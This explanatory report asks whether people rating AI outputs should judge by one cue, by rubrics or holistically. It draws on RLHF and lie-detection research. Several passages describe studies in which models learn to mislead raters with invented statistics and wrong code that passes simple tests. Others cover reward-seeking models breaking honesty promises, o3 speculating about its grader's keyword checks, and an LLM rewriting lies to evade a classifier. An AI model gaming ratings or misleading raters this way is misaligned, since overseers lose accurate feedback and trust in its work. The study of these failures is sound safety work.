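# Simple rules or holistic judgement for people who rate AI outputs that may be made to score well

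## Raters, cues and outputs made to score well

Companies that build AI models pay people to judge the models' outputs. These raters score a single answer or program, or pick the better of two. Often they cannot fully check an output because it is long, the subject is unfamiliar or time is short, so they rely on cues, which are observable features they take as signs of quality or truth. Whoever writes their instructions can name one cue to judge, give them a list of criteria, or let them choose what to consider.

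For example, a rater might have three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long article is right. Her employer has told her to ignore tone, layout and her own hunches, and to score only how specific the answer is. The question is what would happen if money moved towards open-access journals. One answer is a general argument that publishers would end up with more funds, since they might attract more authors. The other has the same conclusion but supports it with named economists, a year and a gain of $16 billion a year for the United States economy. The second answer scores much higher for specificity, but both answers are wrong and the model made up the statistics.

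The answers and the time limit are real, but the instruction is invented. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) took one answer from a language model before it was trained on human preferences and the other from the same model afterwards, and let raters judge as they liked. The rater who saw the answer with the statistics approved it, gave the statistics as a reason, and so had found something close to the specificity rule unaided.

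Judging by a single cue can work. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that people who judged stories only by how detailed they were could tell true from false better than people who judged truthfulness directly. But the storytellers had not practised on thousands of earlier verdicts, whereas a model in training does something very similar.

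### Where the ratings go

The best-known use of ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between pairs of outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the first model, now called the policy, generates many outputs, the reward model scores each one, and the developers adjust the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

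The fitting step usually rests on one formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives in compact form:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two outputs, r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts that raters will prefer each output half the time. If they differ by 2, it predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring output about 88% of the time. The formula has no term for whether either output is correct, so if raters prefer answers that contain numbers, r will be higher for those answers.

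Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward measures what the developer really wants, such as a correct answer, and establishing it may take several experts with no time limit. The human reward is the verdict of an individual rater in a hurry. The training reward is an inexpensive automatic imitation of the human reward, and developers optimise the policy against it alone. The human and training rewards are each a substitute for the reward before them and inherit its faults.

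Lambert describes developers and data vendors signing a contract and agreeing on detailed instructions for raters, including corner cases and priorities, before the first weekly batch of preferences arrives. He also notes that some of the worst biases, such as a liking for answers that flatter the reader's own views, fall outside the criteria people think to write down. AI models now supply much of the feedback that people once gave, but Lambert says the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset.

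People also use ratings to compare finished models. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better reply, and companies advertise the resulting rankings. A third use is auditing, where a person inspects work a model has already done, perhaps because an automated monitor flagged it.

How a rating is used matters because only ratings used in training directly change later outputs. An auditor who falls for an invented statistic makes one mistake, but a rater who falls for it during training also helps teach the policy that invented statistics earn high ratings, so later raters will see more of them. In practice the uses overlap. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on Arena votes, so votes cast to compare models became a training signal. Audits can also affect later outputs, though more slowly, when developers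 turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests and then improve their models against those tests.

### Three ways of judging, and what makes a cue valid

Under a single-cue rule, the rater judges one cue and ignores the rest. The best-studied example is detailedness. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) had raters score stories from 0 to 10 on how much detail they gave about people, places, actions, objects, events and times, and on how complete, concrete and vivid they seemed. The raters did not have to say whether a story was true, because the researchers inferred that from the scores.

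A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with weights. A rater might add two points if an answer addresses the question, add two if it cites the right passage, and subtract one for a false claim. The total is the score. Rubrics work well for human raters, but developers also give them to judge models, which are AI models that score outputs in place of people, and use the totals to train the models being scored.

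In holistic judgement, the rater combines whatever seems relevant into one overall verdict, with no fixed formula. An Arena vote is an example. The rater still uses cues, but nobody has written down which ones or how much each counts, and the rater may not know either.

How well raters can judge outputs from cues depends on cue validity, which is how strongly a cue is associated with the quality or truth it stands for. A common measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the cue's average in good and bad outputs, divided by the cue's standard deviation. A cue with d = 0 doesn't help raters tell good outputs from bad ones. Verschuere and colleagues cite a median d of 0.10 for 88 behavioural cues to lying. At that value, the cue's distributions in lies and truthful statements overlap by 96%.

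A cue's validity depends on which outputs are being rated. In students' answers about an article, specificity may be a decent sign that the student read it, since details are hard to supply otherwise. If the answers come from a policy that has learned to invent figures, specificity may carry no information, or even be a sign of a worse answer, though the same rater scores it just as carefully.

### Where strategically produced outputs come from

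An output is strategically produced when something has shaped it to win a good rating. Selection alone can produce such outputs, so "strategic" here does not imply intent. Gaming means raising the rating without a matching gain in quality, and researchers call it reward hacking when a policy under training does it.

The study by Wen and colleagues is the clearest case of selection. They used a standard RLHF procedure, with no prompt or data meant to encourage deception. When the reward model was trained on Arena votes, human approval of the policy's answers rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness hardly changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. The raters were paid humans judging AI outputs, so the result is directly relevant to the people this report is about, although the policy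 was a 7-billion-parameter model, now far behind the best.

The same researchers tried to catch the misleading outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but on the RLHF policy it did little better than guessing. One possible explanation is that the policy had no plan to mislead and had only kept habits of writing that raters liked. The probe's failure doesn't settle that, but it is a reason not to assume that deception trained into a model on purpose resembles deception that training produces by accident.

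Instructing a model to impress can have the same effect, even with no training on ratings. Kleinberg and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo to rewrite fabricated life stories, at about the same length, so that they might appear truthful to humans. When the stories were rewritten for human readers, people's accuracy in judging them fell to chance. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) let Llama 3.3 revise statements up to ten times, showing it a lie-detecting classifier's verdict after each attempt. The model got 90.6% of lies past the classifier, compared with 52.7% for human writers, but succeeded only 4.2% of the time when asked to make true statements look false. The text analysis suggests this is because the model made generic changes that signal truth, while people made targeted use of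 cues to deception. A writer who can add many general signs of honesty has less need to know which one the judge is looking for. However, the judge in this study was a classifier, and human raters may well react differently.

The remaining source is a model that reasons about its grader, the process that scores it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. They found that metagaming increased during part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. In one transcript, the model speculated that the environment "may evaluate based on presence of certain keywords", a guess at a single-cue rule. Such reasoning was common in some test environments but rare in ordinary use, where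 reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

A model that reasons aloud about a grader may not be acting on that reasoning, and a model that behaves well may still be seeking the grader's approval. Whenever the grader rewards the right thing, seeking its approval leads to the same behaviour as pursuing the developer's aims. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these two motives by training two copies of a model on invented documents to give them different beliefs. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task and the company leadership prefers honesty, while the other read the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty.

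A late checkpoint from o3's training, again without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The documents described an automated grader, so the finding extends to human raters only to the extent that a model responds to their approval in the same way.

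Protecting a rating rule requires different measures for each of these sources. Selection needs a long run of ratings, and it can exploit a rule that the model has never been told. An instruction to impress can work without ratings, given a fair idea of what readers find convincing. A model that reasons about its grader can change its outputs as soon as its beliefs about the rule change, so for such a model it matters a good deal who publishes the rule and where.

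### The problem of systematic human error

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wants outside researchers to work on the weakness of human ratings, which its *Cognitive Science* agenda calls "systematic human error". It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with partners including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The Alignment Project puts the fund at over £15 million.

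The Institute asks how people's ratings can steer a model towards good outputs when the model has more information about the task than either the raters or any AI assistants helping them. It assumes that the outputs have a true quality that someone could in principle establish, even if nobody can see it at once. One or more people express preferences about the outputs, and their judgements are used to align the model. The Institute treats this as a question of mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of a procedure so that fallible participants produce a sound result. Its suggestions include weighting ratings by the rater's confidence, pooling several raters, letting them talk to each other first, and letting them question the model.

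UK AISI writes that non-experts can judge whether to trust an expert's message from surface features such as its "tone, confidence, or crispness". It asks whether similar signals exist for AI models in expert domains, and whether interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, might provide them.

The agenda cites no study for the claim about human experts, and Wen and colleagues give reason for caution. They list assertiveness among the properties that lead raters to approve flawed answers, while the agenda treats a confident manner as a possible sign of trustworthiness. Both could be right about different populations of writers. The difficulty comes from the Institute's last assumption, that the ratings align the model. If crispness earns reward, the model will become crisp whether or not its answers are right. Signals from inside the model might be harder to fake, but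 Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against probes may just make a model better at avoiding them.

Psychologists have studied for decades how people judge by simple rules. But researchers have rarely applied that work to the rating of open-ended text, according to Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal with authors from the Institute.

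### Simple to apply, simple to learn

A rule must be simple for raters to apply it in three minutes, hundreds of times, and agree with one another. That simplicity also makes it easier for the policy to score well. When every rater scores the same visible feature, the ratings are consistent, so the reward model should need fewer examples to learn the pattern. Reinforcement learning can then increase the feature in whatever way is easiest.

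Something similar happened in the programming half of the experiment by Wen and colleagues. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they watched how raters worked. Raters mostly wrote and ran a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the collection and 0 otherwise. This rule's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different raters' verdicts. After training, the model produced wrong programs that passed every test the raters wrote, including tests not used in its training. Raters accepted 47.9% of its wrong programs, up from 29.6%.

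Simplicity alone doesn't seem to be the problem. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, which for a program meant passing the full set of tests (34 on average), the policy became correct more often, and its wrong outputs misled people far less. "Passes all the tests" is as easy to state as "passes two" but much harder to satisfy with a bad program. A short rule can work well or badly, depending on how much easier it is to fake the cue than to do the work. Having no rule didn't protect raters either. In the question-answering half, they judged holistically, with nothing written down for a policy to learn, and their acceptance of wrong answers rose by more than it did for programs.

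## How judging one cue can beat judging everything

In the 1990s Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues began to argue that using a heuristic, or rule of thumb, often involves no loss of accuracy, and that a person who ignores most of the available information can be more accurate as well as faster. They call these rules "fast and frugal". Psychologists had long thought that heuristics save effort but make judgements less accurate, just as one would expect a rater who may look at only one cue to do worse than one who may look at everything.

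Much of their evidence comes from computer simulations with no human judges. The lie detection experiments came later, and the single cue seems to help there partly for a different reason.

### Take-the-best

The best known of these rules is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested on a quiz about which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The person answering knows only some yes-or-no facts, or cues, about each city, such as whether it has a team in the top football league. A cue's validity is the share of right answers it gives among pairs where only one city has the feature. The football cue has a validity of 87%, while a cue no better than chance would have 50%.

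Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, break the rule into three parts:

1. Search: go through the cues in order of validity, best first.
2. Stopping: stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
3. Decision: choose the city that this cue favours.

If the cities don't differ on any cue, the person guesses. The validities in the example below come from Gigerenzer and Goldstein, but the two cities are invented.

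| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 91% | no | no |
| Team in the top football league | 87% | yes | no |
| On the Intercity rail line | 78% | no | yes |
| State capital | 77% | no | yes |
| Has a university | 71% | no | yes |

A person using take-the-best passes over the first two cues, because the cities don't differ on them. She reaches the football team, picks City A and stops. She never finds out about City B's trains, state government or university. If she had counted features instead, City B would have won by three to one.

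The 87% is an average over all pairs that differ on football. Among pairs like this one, where three other cues point the other way, it may well be lower, and take-the-best makes no allowance for that. However many weaker cues disagree, they can't overrule a stronger one, which is why Gigerenzer and Goldstein call the rule noncompensatory. (Their version also has an opening step. If the person has heard of only one of the cities, she picks that one. A rater has both outputs in front of her, so the step has no obvious counterpart in rating.)

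Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with five ways of adding up all the evidence. They tested the methods on every pair of the 83 largest German cities, simulating people who knew different amounts about them. The most sophisticated rival was multiple regression, a statistical method that weights the cues to best fit the known populations. Take-the-best was about as accurate as regression (65.8% versus 65.7% correct), while using only about 6 of the 20 available facts per pair. However, the researchers supplied the cues in the right order, which someone would have to discover in real life.

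### Trees for judging one thing at a time

Take-the-best suits a rater who must pick the better of two outputs. For a rater who scores a single output, the same family of rules includes the fast-and-frugal tree. This is a short series of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and at every question at least one of the answers leads straight to a verdict. An invented tree for answers about a long article might run:

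1. Does the answer address the question? If not, reject it.
2. Does the passage it quotes appear in the article? If not, reject it.
3. Does that passage support the conclusion? If so, accept the answer. If not, reject it.

A rater adding up points on a rubric could let clear organisation make up for an invented quotation. This tree prevents that, because she rejects any answer with an invented quotation before considering how well organised it is. All the early exits here lead to rejection, so the tree should let few bad answers through but also exclude some good ones. A designer who worried more about losing good answers would make one of the early exits lead to acceptance.

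Gigerenzer and Goldstein mention a medical rule of this kind, devised by the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues. The rule used three yes-or-no cues, taken in order, and sorted heart-attack patients into high and low risk more accurately than standard statistical methods that used up to 19 variables.

A single-cue rule is cruder than take-the-best or a tree, because the rater has no second cue to use when the first doesn't decide. With a yes-or-no cue, this would happen often. In Germany, the national capital is always the larger city in a pair, but only 2% of city pairs include it. A graded cue, such as how detailed a story is on a scale from 0 to 10, is more practical, since most outputs will differ on it at least a little.

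### When it helps to ignore information

One favourable case is a cue that outweighs all the others combined. Suppose four cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the top cue separates two outputs, the other three can't reverse the verdict, because together they come to only 7. If it doesn't, the same holds for the second cue against the two below it. Adding up the weights and taking the best cue therefore always give the same answer. In general this happens when, for every cue k out of n,

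$$w_k > w_{k+1} + w_{k+2} + \dots + w_n$$

This only makes the simple rule as accurate as weighing all the cues, though, because someone who knew the true weights could add everything up and do just as well. Take-the-best can do better than other methods only if they use the wrong weights, which is most likely when they have few cases to learn from.

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this with a standard result from statistics:

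$$\text{total error} = (\text{bias})^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

If someone works out a separate prediction rule from each of many samples of cases, bias is the distance between the average of those rules and the truth. Variance is how much the rules differ from one sample to the next, and noise is whatever nobody could have predicted. A rigid method with a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1 would have a total error of 5 before noise, so it would beat a flexible method with no bias and a variance of 9. With three times as much data, the variances might fall to a third, and the flexible method would then have the lower error, 3 against about 4.3.

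The same thing happens with real data. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of varying complexity to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. The more complex the curve, the better it fitted the sample. But a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted temperatures outside the sample. The complex curves predicted badly because they had also fitted the random variation in those 30 days. In a simulated climate whose true pattern was a polynomial of degree 3, a degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the true pattern.

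Take-the-best benefits in the same way. It uses the data only to order the cues, not to estimate how they depend on one another. Across 20 prediction problems, including school dropout rates in Chicago, it predicted new cases better than multiple regression on average, while using 2.4 cues per decision instead of 7.7.

In 2003, critics including Chater and Oaksford compared take-the-best with a neural network and other more complex methods, again on the German cities. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, take-the-best matched or beat the other methods when they all learned from no more than 40% of the cities, and lost when they learned from more. Henry Brighton later pointed out that the test had included the cities used for learning, which favours methods that fit chance patterns in those cities. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best did better than the other methods at every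 sample size.

That answers this particular objection but doesn't make the rule safe everywhere. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial worlds and compared take-the-best with a variant that takes account of how the cues depend on each other. The variant was more accurate in the world where each cue outweighed those below it and the cues were unrelated. Take-the-best had no bias there, but it had more variance. Take-the-best was more accurate in the other world, where every cue was tied as closely as possible to the answer and the cues differed mainly in how often they separated two cases. So the simplest way of using a dominant cue isn't always the most accurate.

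For AI developers, how well the argument from scarce data applies depends on who weighs the cues. A company with many ratings checked against correct answers could estimate weights well, so it would have little statistical reason to discard cues. The argument applies better to a rater who seldom learns whether her verdicts were right, because she has almost nothing to estimate weights from, provided that someone else has found out which cue is best. It also assumes that the cues will remain as informative as they were in the sample. That is reasonable when people use football teams to judge which German cities are larger, because cities don't acquire teams to look larger.

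### Nine experiments on lies

Lie detection looks like a good place to try a single cue. People judging whether someone is lying are right only about four percentage points more often than chance, according to an analysis of 24,483 people that Verschuere and colleagues cite. The usual remedy has been to teach more cues. After the attacks of September 2001, a $900 million American programme trained airport staff to look for 92 of them. Verschuere and colleagues instead told people to judge only one.

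Their first experiments used 64 alibis written by Dutch students. Half of the students truthfully described how they had spent the past quarter of an hour on campus. The other half had just acted out the theft of an exam and invented an innocent account. Each rater read 16 alibis. Some scored how truthful each one was, from −100 to +100, using any cue they liked. Others scored only how detailed it was, or only how verifiable, meaning that a camera, a payment record or a witness could confirm it. The researchers didn't tell these raters that the study involved lying.

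The results below use Cohen's d in a slightly different way from before. For most of these studies, the researchers took each rater's average score for truths, subtracted that rater's average score for lies, and divided the mean of these differences by their standard deviation. If the differences follow a normal curve, a d of 1.11 means about 87% of raters scored truths higher than lies on average, and a d of 0.06 means about 52% did.

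| Study | Who judged what | One good cue | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 students, written alibis | verifiability: d = 0.89 | unguided: d = 0.10 |
| 2 and 3 | 338 people online, same alibis | detail: d = 1.11; verifiability: d = 1.05 | unguided: d = 0.06 |
| 4 | 192 people online, German interview transcripts | detail: d = 0.75 | unguided: d = 0.01 |
| 5 | 150 people online, written alibis | detail, purpose hidden: d = 1.02 | detail, purpose explained: d = 0.97 |
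| 6 | 4 interviewers, 44 live interviews | detail with a cut-off: 79% correct | none |
| 7 | 171 people, mostly students, 12 videos | detail: d = 1.73 | gaze aversion: d = 0.21 |
| 8 | 99 people online, transcripts | detail: 58.93% correct | four cues: 54.26% correct |
| 9 | 382 people online, shortened transcripts | detail with a cut-off: 66.41% correct | four cues: 59.14% correct |

A large d doesn't mean raters can sort individual statements reliably. In Studies 2 and 3 the researchers averaged all the raters' scores for each alibi, found the best cut-off in one study and applied it to the other. This method classified 65% to 67% of the alibis correctly when raters scored detail, 69% or 70% when they scored verifiability, and 50% to 52% when they judged without guidance.

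The unguided result also varied between studies. The overall d of 0.06 combines 0.39 in Study 2 with −0.10 in Study 3, according to the supplement by Verschuere and colleagues, and the researchers had not planned to merge the two. The d for detail was similar in both studies, at 1.06 and 1.15.

In Studies 2 and 3, 37% of the unguided raters said they had relied most on something to do with detail, so the group was not simply unaware of that cue. They may have combined it with worse cues, or disagreed about whether more detail was a good or bad sign. Either way, knowing that detail might matter helped them little without an instruction to rely on it alone.

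Study 6 is the closest to practical use. Students either looked for a place to study or stole a mock exam, then all claimed to have been looking for a place to study. They had ten minutes to prepare and could earn course credits for a credible account. The interviewer asked for as much detail as possible, scored the account from 0 to 10 straight afterwards, and counted a score of 6 or more as the truth. This rule correctly classified 91% of the true accounts but only 67% of the lies, for an overall accuracy of 79%. The study had no unguided group to compare this with.

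Study 7 tested whether any single cue would work. People around the world believe that liars look away, but research shows that they hardly do so more than anyone else. Raters scored gaze aversion very accurately. Their scores had a correlation of 0.94 with stopwatch measurements, compared with only 0.74 between scores for detail and trained coders' counts. Yet the gaze scores were almost useless for identifying liars. A company that checks its raters by how well they agree therefore learns whether they can all see a cue, but not whether the cue is useful.

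### One cue against four

Most of these experiments compared raters who used one good cue with raters who had no guidance. In the public reports in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one referee objected that unguided raters are a poor test of using many cues, since they may not know any good ones. Another complained that the two groups had answered different questions, and thought that scoring a text for detail looked more like labelling it than detecting a lie. Verschuere and colleagues replied that asking directly about truthfulness is the usual comparison in their field. The editors also wanted new experiments, so the researchers added Studies 8 and 9.

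Every rater judged whether statements were true or false. Before doing so, one group scored only detail, while the other scored detail and three more cues: emotion, unexpected complications, and admitting gaps in memory. The group with one cue did better, but the test favoured it. Admitting gaps in memory did not distinguish truths from lies in these statements when trained coders scored it (d = 0.00), and the raters themselves found slightly more of it in the lies, although the researchers had told them that truths contain more.

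Study 9 replaced that cue with spontaneous corrections, which had a d of 0.63, and the gap between the groups grew. The four-cue group's detail scores separated truths from lies almost as well as the one-cue group's (d = 1.21 against 1.25), so the four-cue raters must have lost accuracy in turning their scores into a verdict. However, the researchers had also started telling the one-cue group to call a statement true if it scored 6 or more, while giving the four-cue group no formula for combining its scores.

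Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, separated the effect of using one cue from the effect of having a cut-off in a new replication with 549 participants. Raters who had one cue and the cut-off were right 67% of the time, compared with 64.2% for raters who had four cues and 62.4% for raters who had one cue and no cut-off.

The original advantage of about 7 points shrank to about 3, with a Bayes factor of only 1.23 in favour of a real difference. Dropping three cues did not by itself improve accuracy, but adding a cut-off to the remaining cue raised it by nearly 5 points. The studies never gave the four-cue group a fixed formula, so they don't show whether one cue beats several cues properly combined. They do suggest that raters need to know which score means "accept" at least as much as they need a short list of cues.

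### Can raters really ignore the rest?

Raters who follow a single-cue rule must disregard things they can plainly see. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), including Bruno Verschuere, tested such a rule in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, using statements from the live interviews of Study 6. Raters using the detail rule with a cut-off of 6 were more accurate than unguided raters in all three experiments (60.9% against 52.6%, 71.8% against 56.9%, and 73.4% against 48.2%). In the first experiment, it made no clear difference whether people read the statements or watched them on video.

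The other two experiments included videos chosen to mislead, in which the truth-tellers tended to look away and the liars looked at the interviewer. In the second experiment, raters using the detail rule were right about these videos 59.5% of the time, only slightly more often than unguided raters, at 56.8%. In the third, new participants watched the same videos, and those using the rule were right 68% of the time, compared with 39.4% for unguided raters. Raters told to judge gaze, and to trust people who kept eye contact, were right 19% of the time. On ordinary videos, raters using the gaze rule had done no better than chance.

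Even in the third experiment, the detail rule did worse on the misleading videos than on the others, where it reached 79.3%. Lob and colleagues conclude, perhaps rightly, that the rule doesn't fully protect people from misleading behaviour. Raters applied the cut-off as instructed more than 90% of the time, so if the liars' steady gaze influenced them, it probably did so by making the stories seem more detailed. In the first experiment, 10 of the 24 people who used the detail rule on videos said they had also used nonverbal cues.

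But the two sets of videos differed in more than gaze. The original interviewers had scored the truths 4 points higher than the lies for detail in the ordinary set, but only 2 points higher in the misleading one. A weaker cue would lower accuracy even if every rater ignored the speakers' eyes. Comparing the rule with unguided judgement on the same videos avoids this problem, and there the rule did better both times, though once by very little.

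Raters of AI answers need the same kind of discipline when an employer tells them to ignore tone and layout. These results give some hope that they can manage it, but they may still judge a fluent answer to be more specific than it is.

### Where detail is a good sign

Lob and colleagues think a single cue works when it is much more informative than the others, which they call cue dominance. They believe detail is such a cue in lie detection. But an older review of studies with trained coders found an average d of only about 0.3 for detail, and the effects in these experiments are several times larger. Lob and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the setting. People gave alibis about a recent event to friendly interviewers who encouraged them to say more, which gave truth-tellers ample opportunity to supply details that liars lack.

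The evidence is also narrower than the number of studies suggests. Well over a thousand people acted as raters, but the nine studies by Verschuere and colleagues used only three collections of statements, all by students who lied because a researcher told them to. Lob and colleagues reused one of the three.

In their replies to the referees, Verschuere and colleagues accept that detail is a sign of truth only in accounts of personal experience, and only when honest people are able and willing to be specific. Few AI outputs meet these conditions. An AI agent's report of what it did on a task might come closest, but none of these experiments used one. For an answer about economics or a piece of code, another cue may well be better, and someone would have to find and measure it before telling raters to ignore the rest.

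One of the referees also saw the danger of gaming, writing that anyone who spreads lies professionally can add detail, so the findings shouldn't be applied to organised misinformation. Verschuere and colleagues answered with what researchers call the liar's dilemma. Detail makes a lie more convincing, but an investigator could check each added detail and find it false.

The dilemma arises only when someone might check the details. A suspect who invents a witness has to worry that the police will look for that witness. A language model that invents a statistic, or adds detail to someone else's lie, is penalized only if a rater looks the claim up, and a rater who has three minutes and is told to score only specificity has neither the time nor a reason to check.

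In the published paper, Verschuere and colleagues do not claim that the rule would still work under such pressure. The liars in their experiments could gain at most some course credits. They warn that when the stakes are higher, liars are more likely to rework their stories to seem credible, for example by adding detail.

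## How holistic judgement compares with scoring by fixed criteria

In the lie-detection experiments, raters with four cues had to combine their scores in their heads. Psychologists have compared this way of combining evidence with using a formula since the 1940s, mostly by studying experts who predict how patients, students or job applicants will do. A weighted rubric is one such formula, although a rater must still judge each criterion first.

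### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik thought of people as judging what they cannot see directly through a set of cues, which act like a lens. A Brunswik Society (2025) primer describes an early use of this idea, a 1955 study in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. A psychologist's "achievement" is the correlation between her estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median achievement was 0.47.

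That figure alone doesn't show why the psychologists weren't more accurate. Inkblot responses may be only weakly related to IQ, the psychologists may have relied on the wrong features, or they may have treated similar patients differently. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out an equation that separates these explanations. It uses two formulas, both weighted sums of the same cues, one to predict the truth and the other to predict the person's verdicts.

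$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

- $r_a$ is achievement, the correlation between verdicts and truth.
- $R_e$ is predictability, or how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth.
- $G$ is matching, the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It equals 1 if the person weights the cues in the right proportions.
- $R_s$ is consistency, or how well the person's own formula predicts her verdicts.
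- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It rises above 0 if she notices something relevant that is not among the cues, or combines the cues in a valid way that no weighted sum can express.

Suppose the quality of an AI model's answers depends on two unrelated cues, how well the sources support the answer and how well organised it is, with correct weights of 4 and 3. The best formula based on these cues has a predictability of 0.8. Anna weights the cues correctly on average, but her weights drift from one answer to the next, so her consistency is 0.6. Ben is perfectly consistent but judges organisation alone, so his matching score is 0.6. Neither notices anything beyond the two cues, so C is 0.

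| Rater | Matching | Consistency | Achievement | Achievement of the rater's own formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Anna and Ben are equally accurate but need different help. A formula that applied Anna's average weights every time would be far more accurate than Anna. Ben already applies his rule perfectly, so a formula that copied it would be no more accurate than he is, because his errors come from the rule itself.

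Most people have some of both faults. Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgement tasks, covering almost 320,000 judgements. Average achievement was 0.55, with matching at 0.81, consistency at 0.80 and predictability at 0.79. Replacing the people with formulas that copied their weights would have raised achievement to 0.64. A smaller review, *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, put average achievement at 0.42 across 43 tasks, and at 0.22 in psychology.

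People also matched the true weights less well when they had more than three cues, at 0.71 compared with 0.88. A holistic rater reading a long answer has many more than three. But the tasks also differed in other ways, so the extra cues may not explain the whole gap.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared a statistical formula with the informal judgement of clinicians. The formula did at least as well in every study, though many of the formulas were far from optimal. The clinicians always had the facts that went into the formula, and in several studies they had more.

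The same pattern holds in hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies. Experts judged applicants from information such as tests, interviews and records, and a formula combined the same kinds of information. The formula never used information the experts lacked. The figures below are the average correlations of the expert judgements and the formula scores with how the applicants later did.

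| Outcome | Formula | Expert impression |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Fitted weights predict better in the sample they come from than in new samples, and the researchers corrected for this. Under their strictest correction, the formula no longer predicted better than the experts for two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not predict better than the formula for any. The formula's advantage is large for job performance. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires 30% of applicants would make a quarter fewer correct decisions by relying on expert impressions instead of the formula.

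They explain the result with the lens model. An expert might weigh past accomplishments more heavily for one candidate than for another because something in the interview seemed to call for it. Such adjustments could in principle help, but on average they make her predictions worse.

Kuncel and colleagues draw two lessons from earlier reviews, including one by William Grove and colleagues in 2000. The first is that the type of formula matters less than whether a formula or a person combines the information. The second is that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. This second lesson is encouraging for rubrics, which leave the collecting to the rater. For the Apgar score, for example, someone at the birth gives a newborn 0, 1 or 2 for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, and the total replaces an overall impression of the baby's health.

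The weights in a rubric don't have to be exact, either. In 1979 Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, argued for "improper" formulas, whose weights haven't been optimised, such as those that weight every cue equally. The example of Anna and Ben shows why they work. Weighting both cues equally would give a matching score of 0.99 and an achievement of 0.79, against 0.80 for the ideal weights. Swapping the weights, so that organisation counted 4 and sources 3, would lower achievement only to 0.77. But if the formula penalised good organisation, with weights of 4 and −3, achievement would fall to 0.22.

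A rubric writer mainly has to choose relevant criteria and know whether more or less of each is better. Kuncel and colleagues think this direction is very unlikely to reverse in hiring, and they know of no recorded case. That assumption is reasonable for intelligence tests and work records, but much less safe for features of AI outputs such as specificity, once a policy has learned to invent statistics.

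### What a formula leaves out

Meehl gave the classic example of when a person should overrule a formula. The formula might predict that a certain professor will almost surely go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction. Broken legs are too rare to include in the formula, even though one is decisive when it happens.

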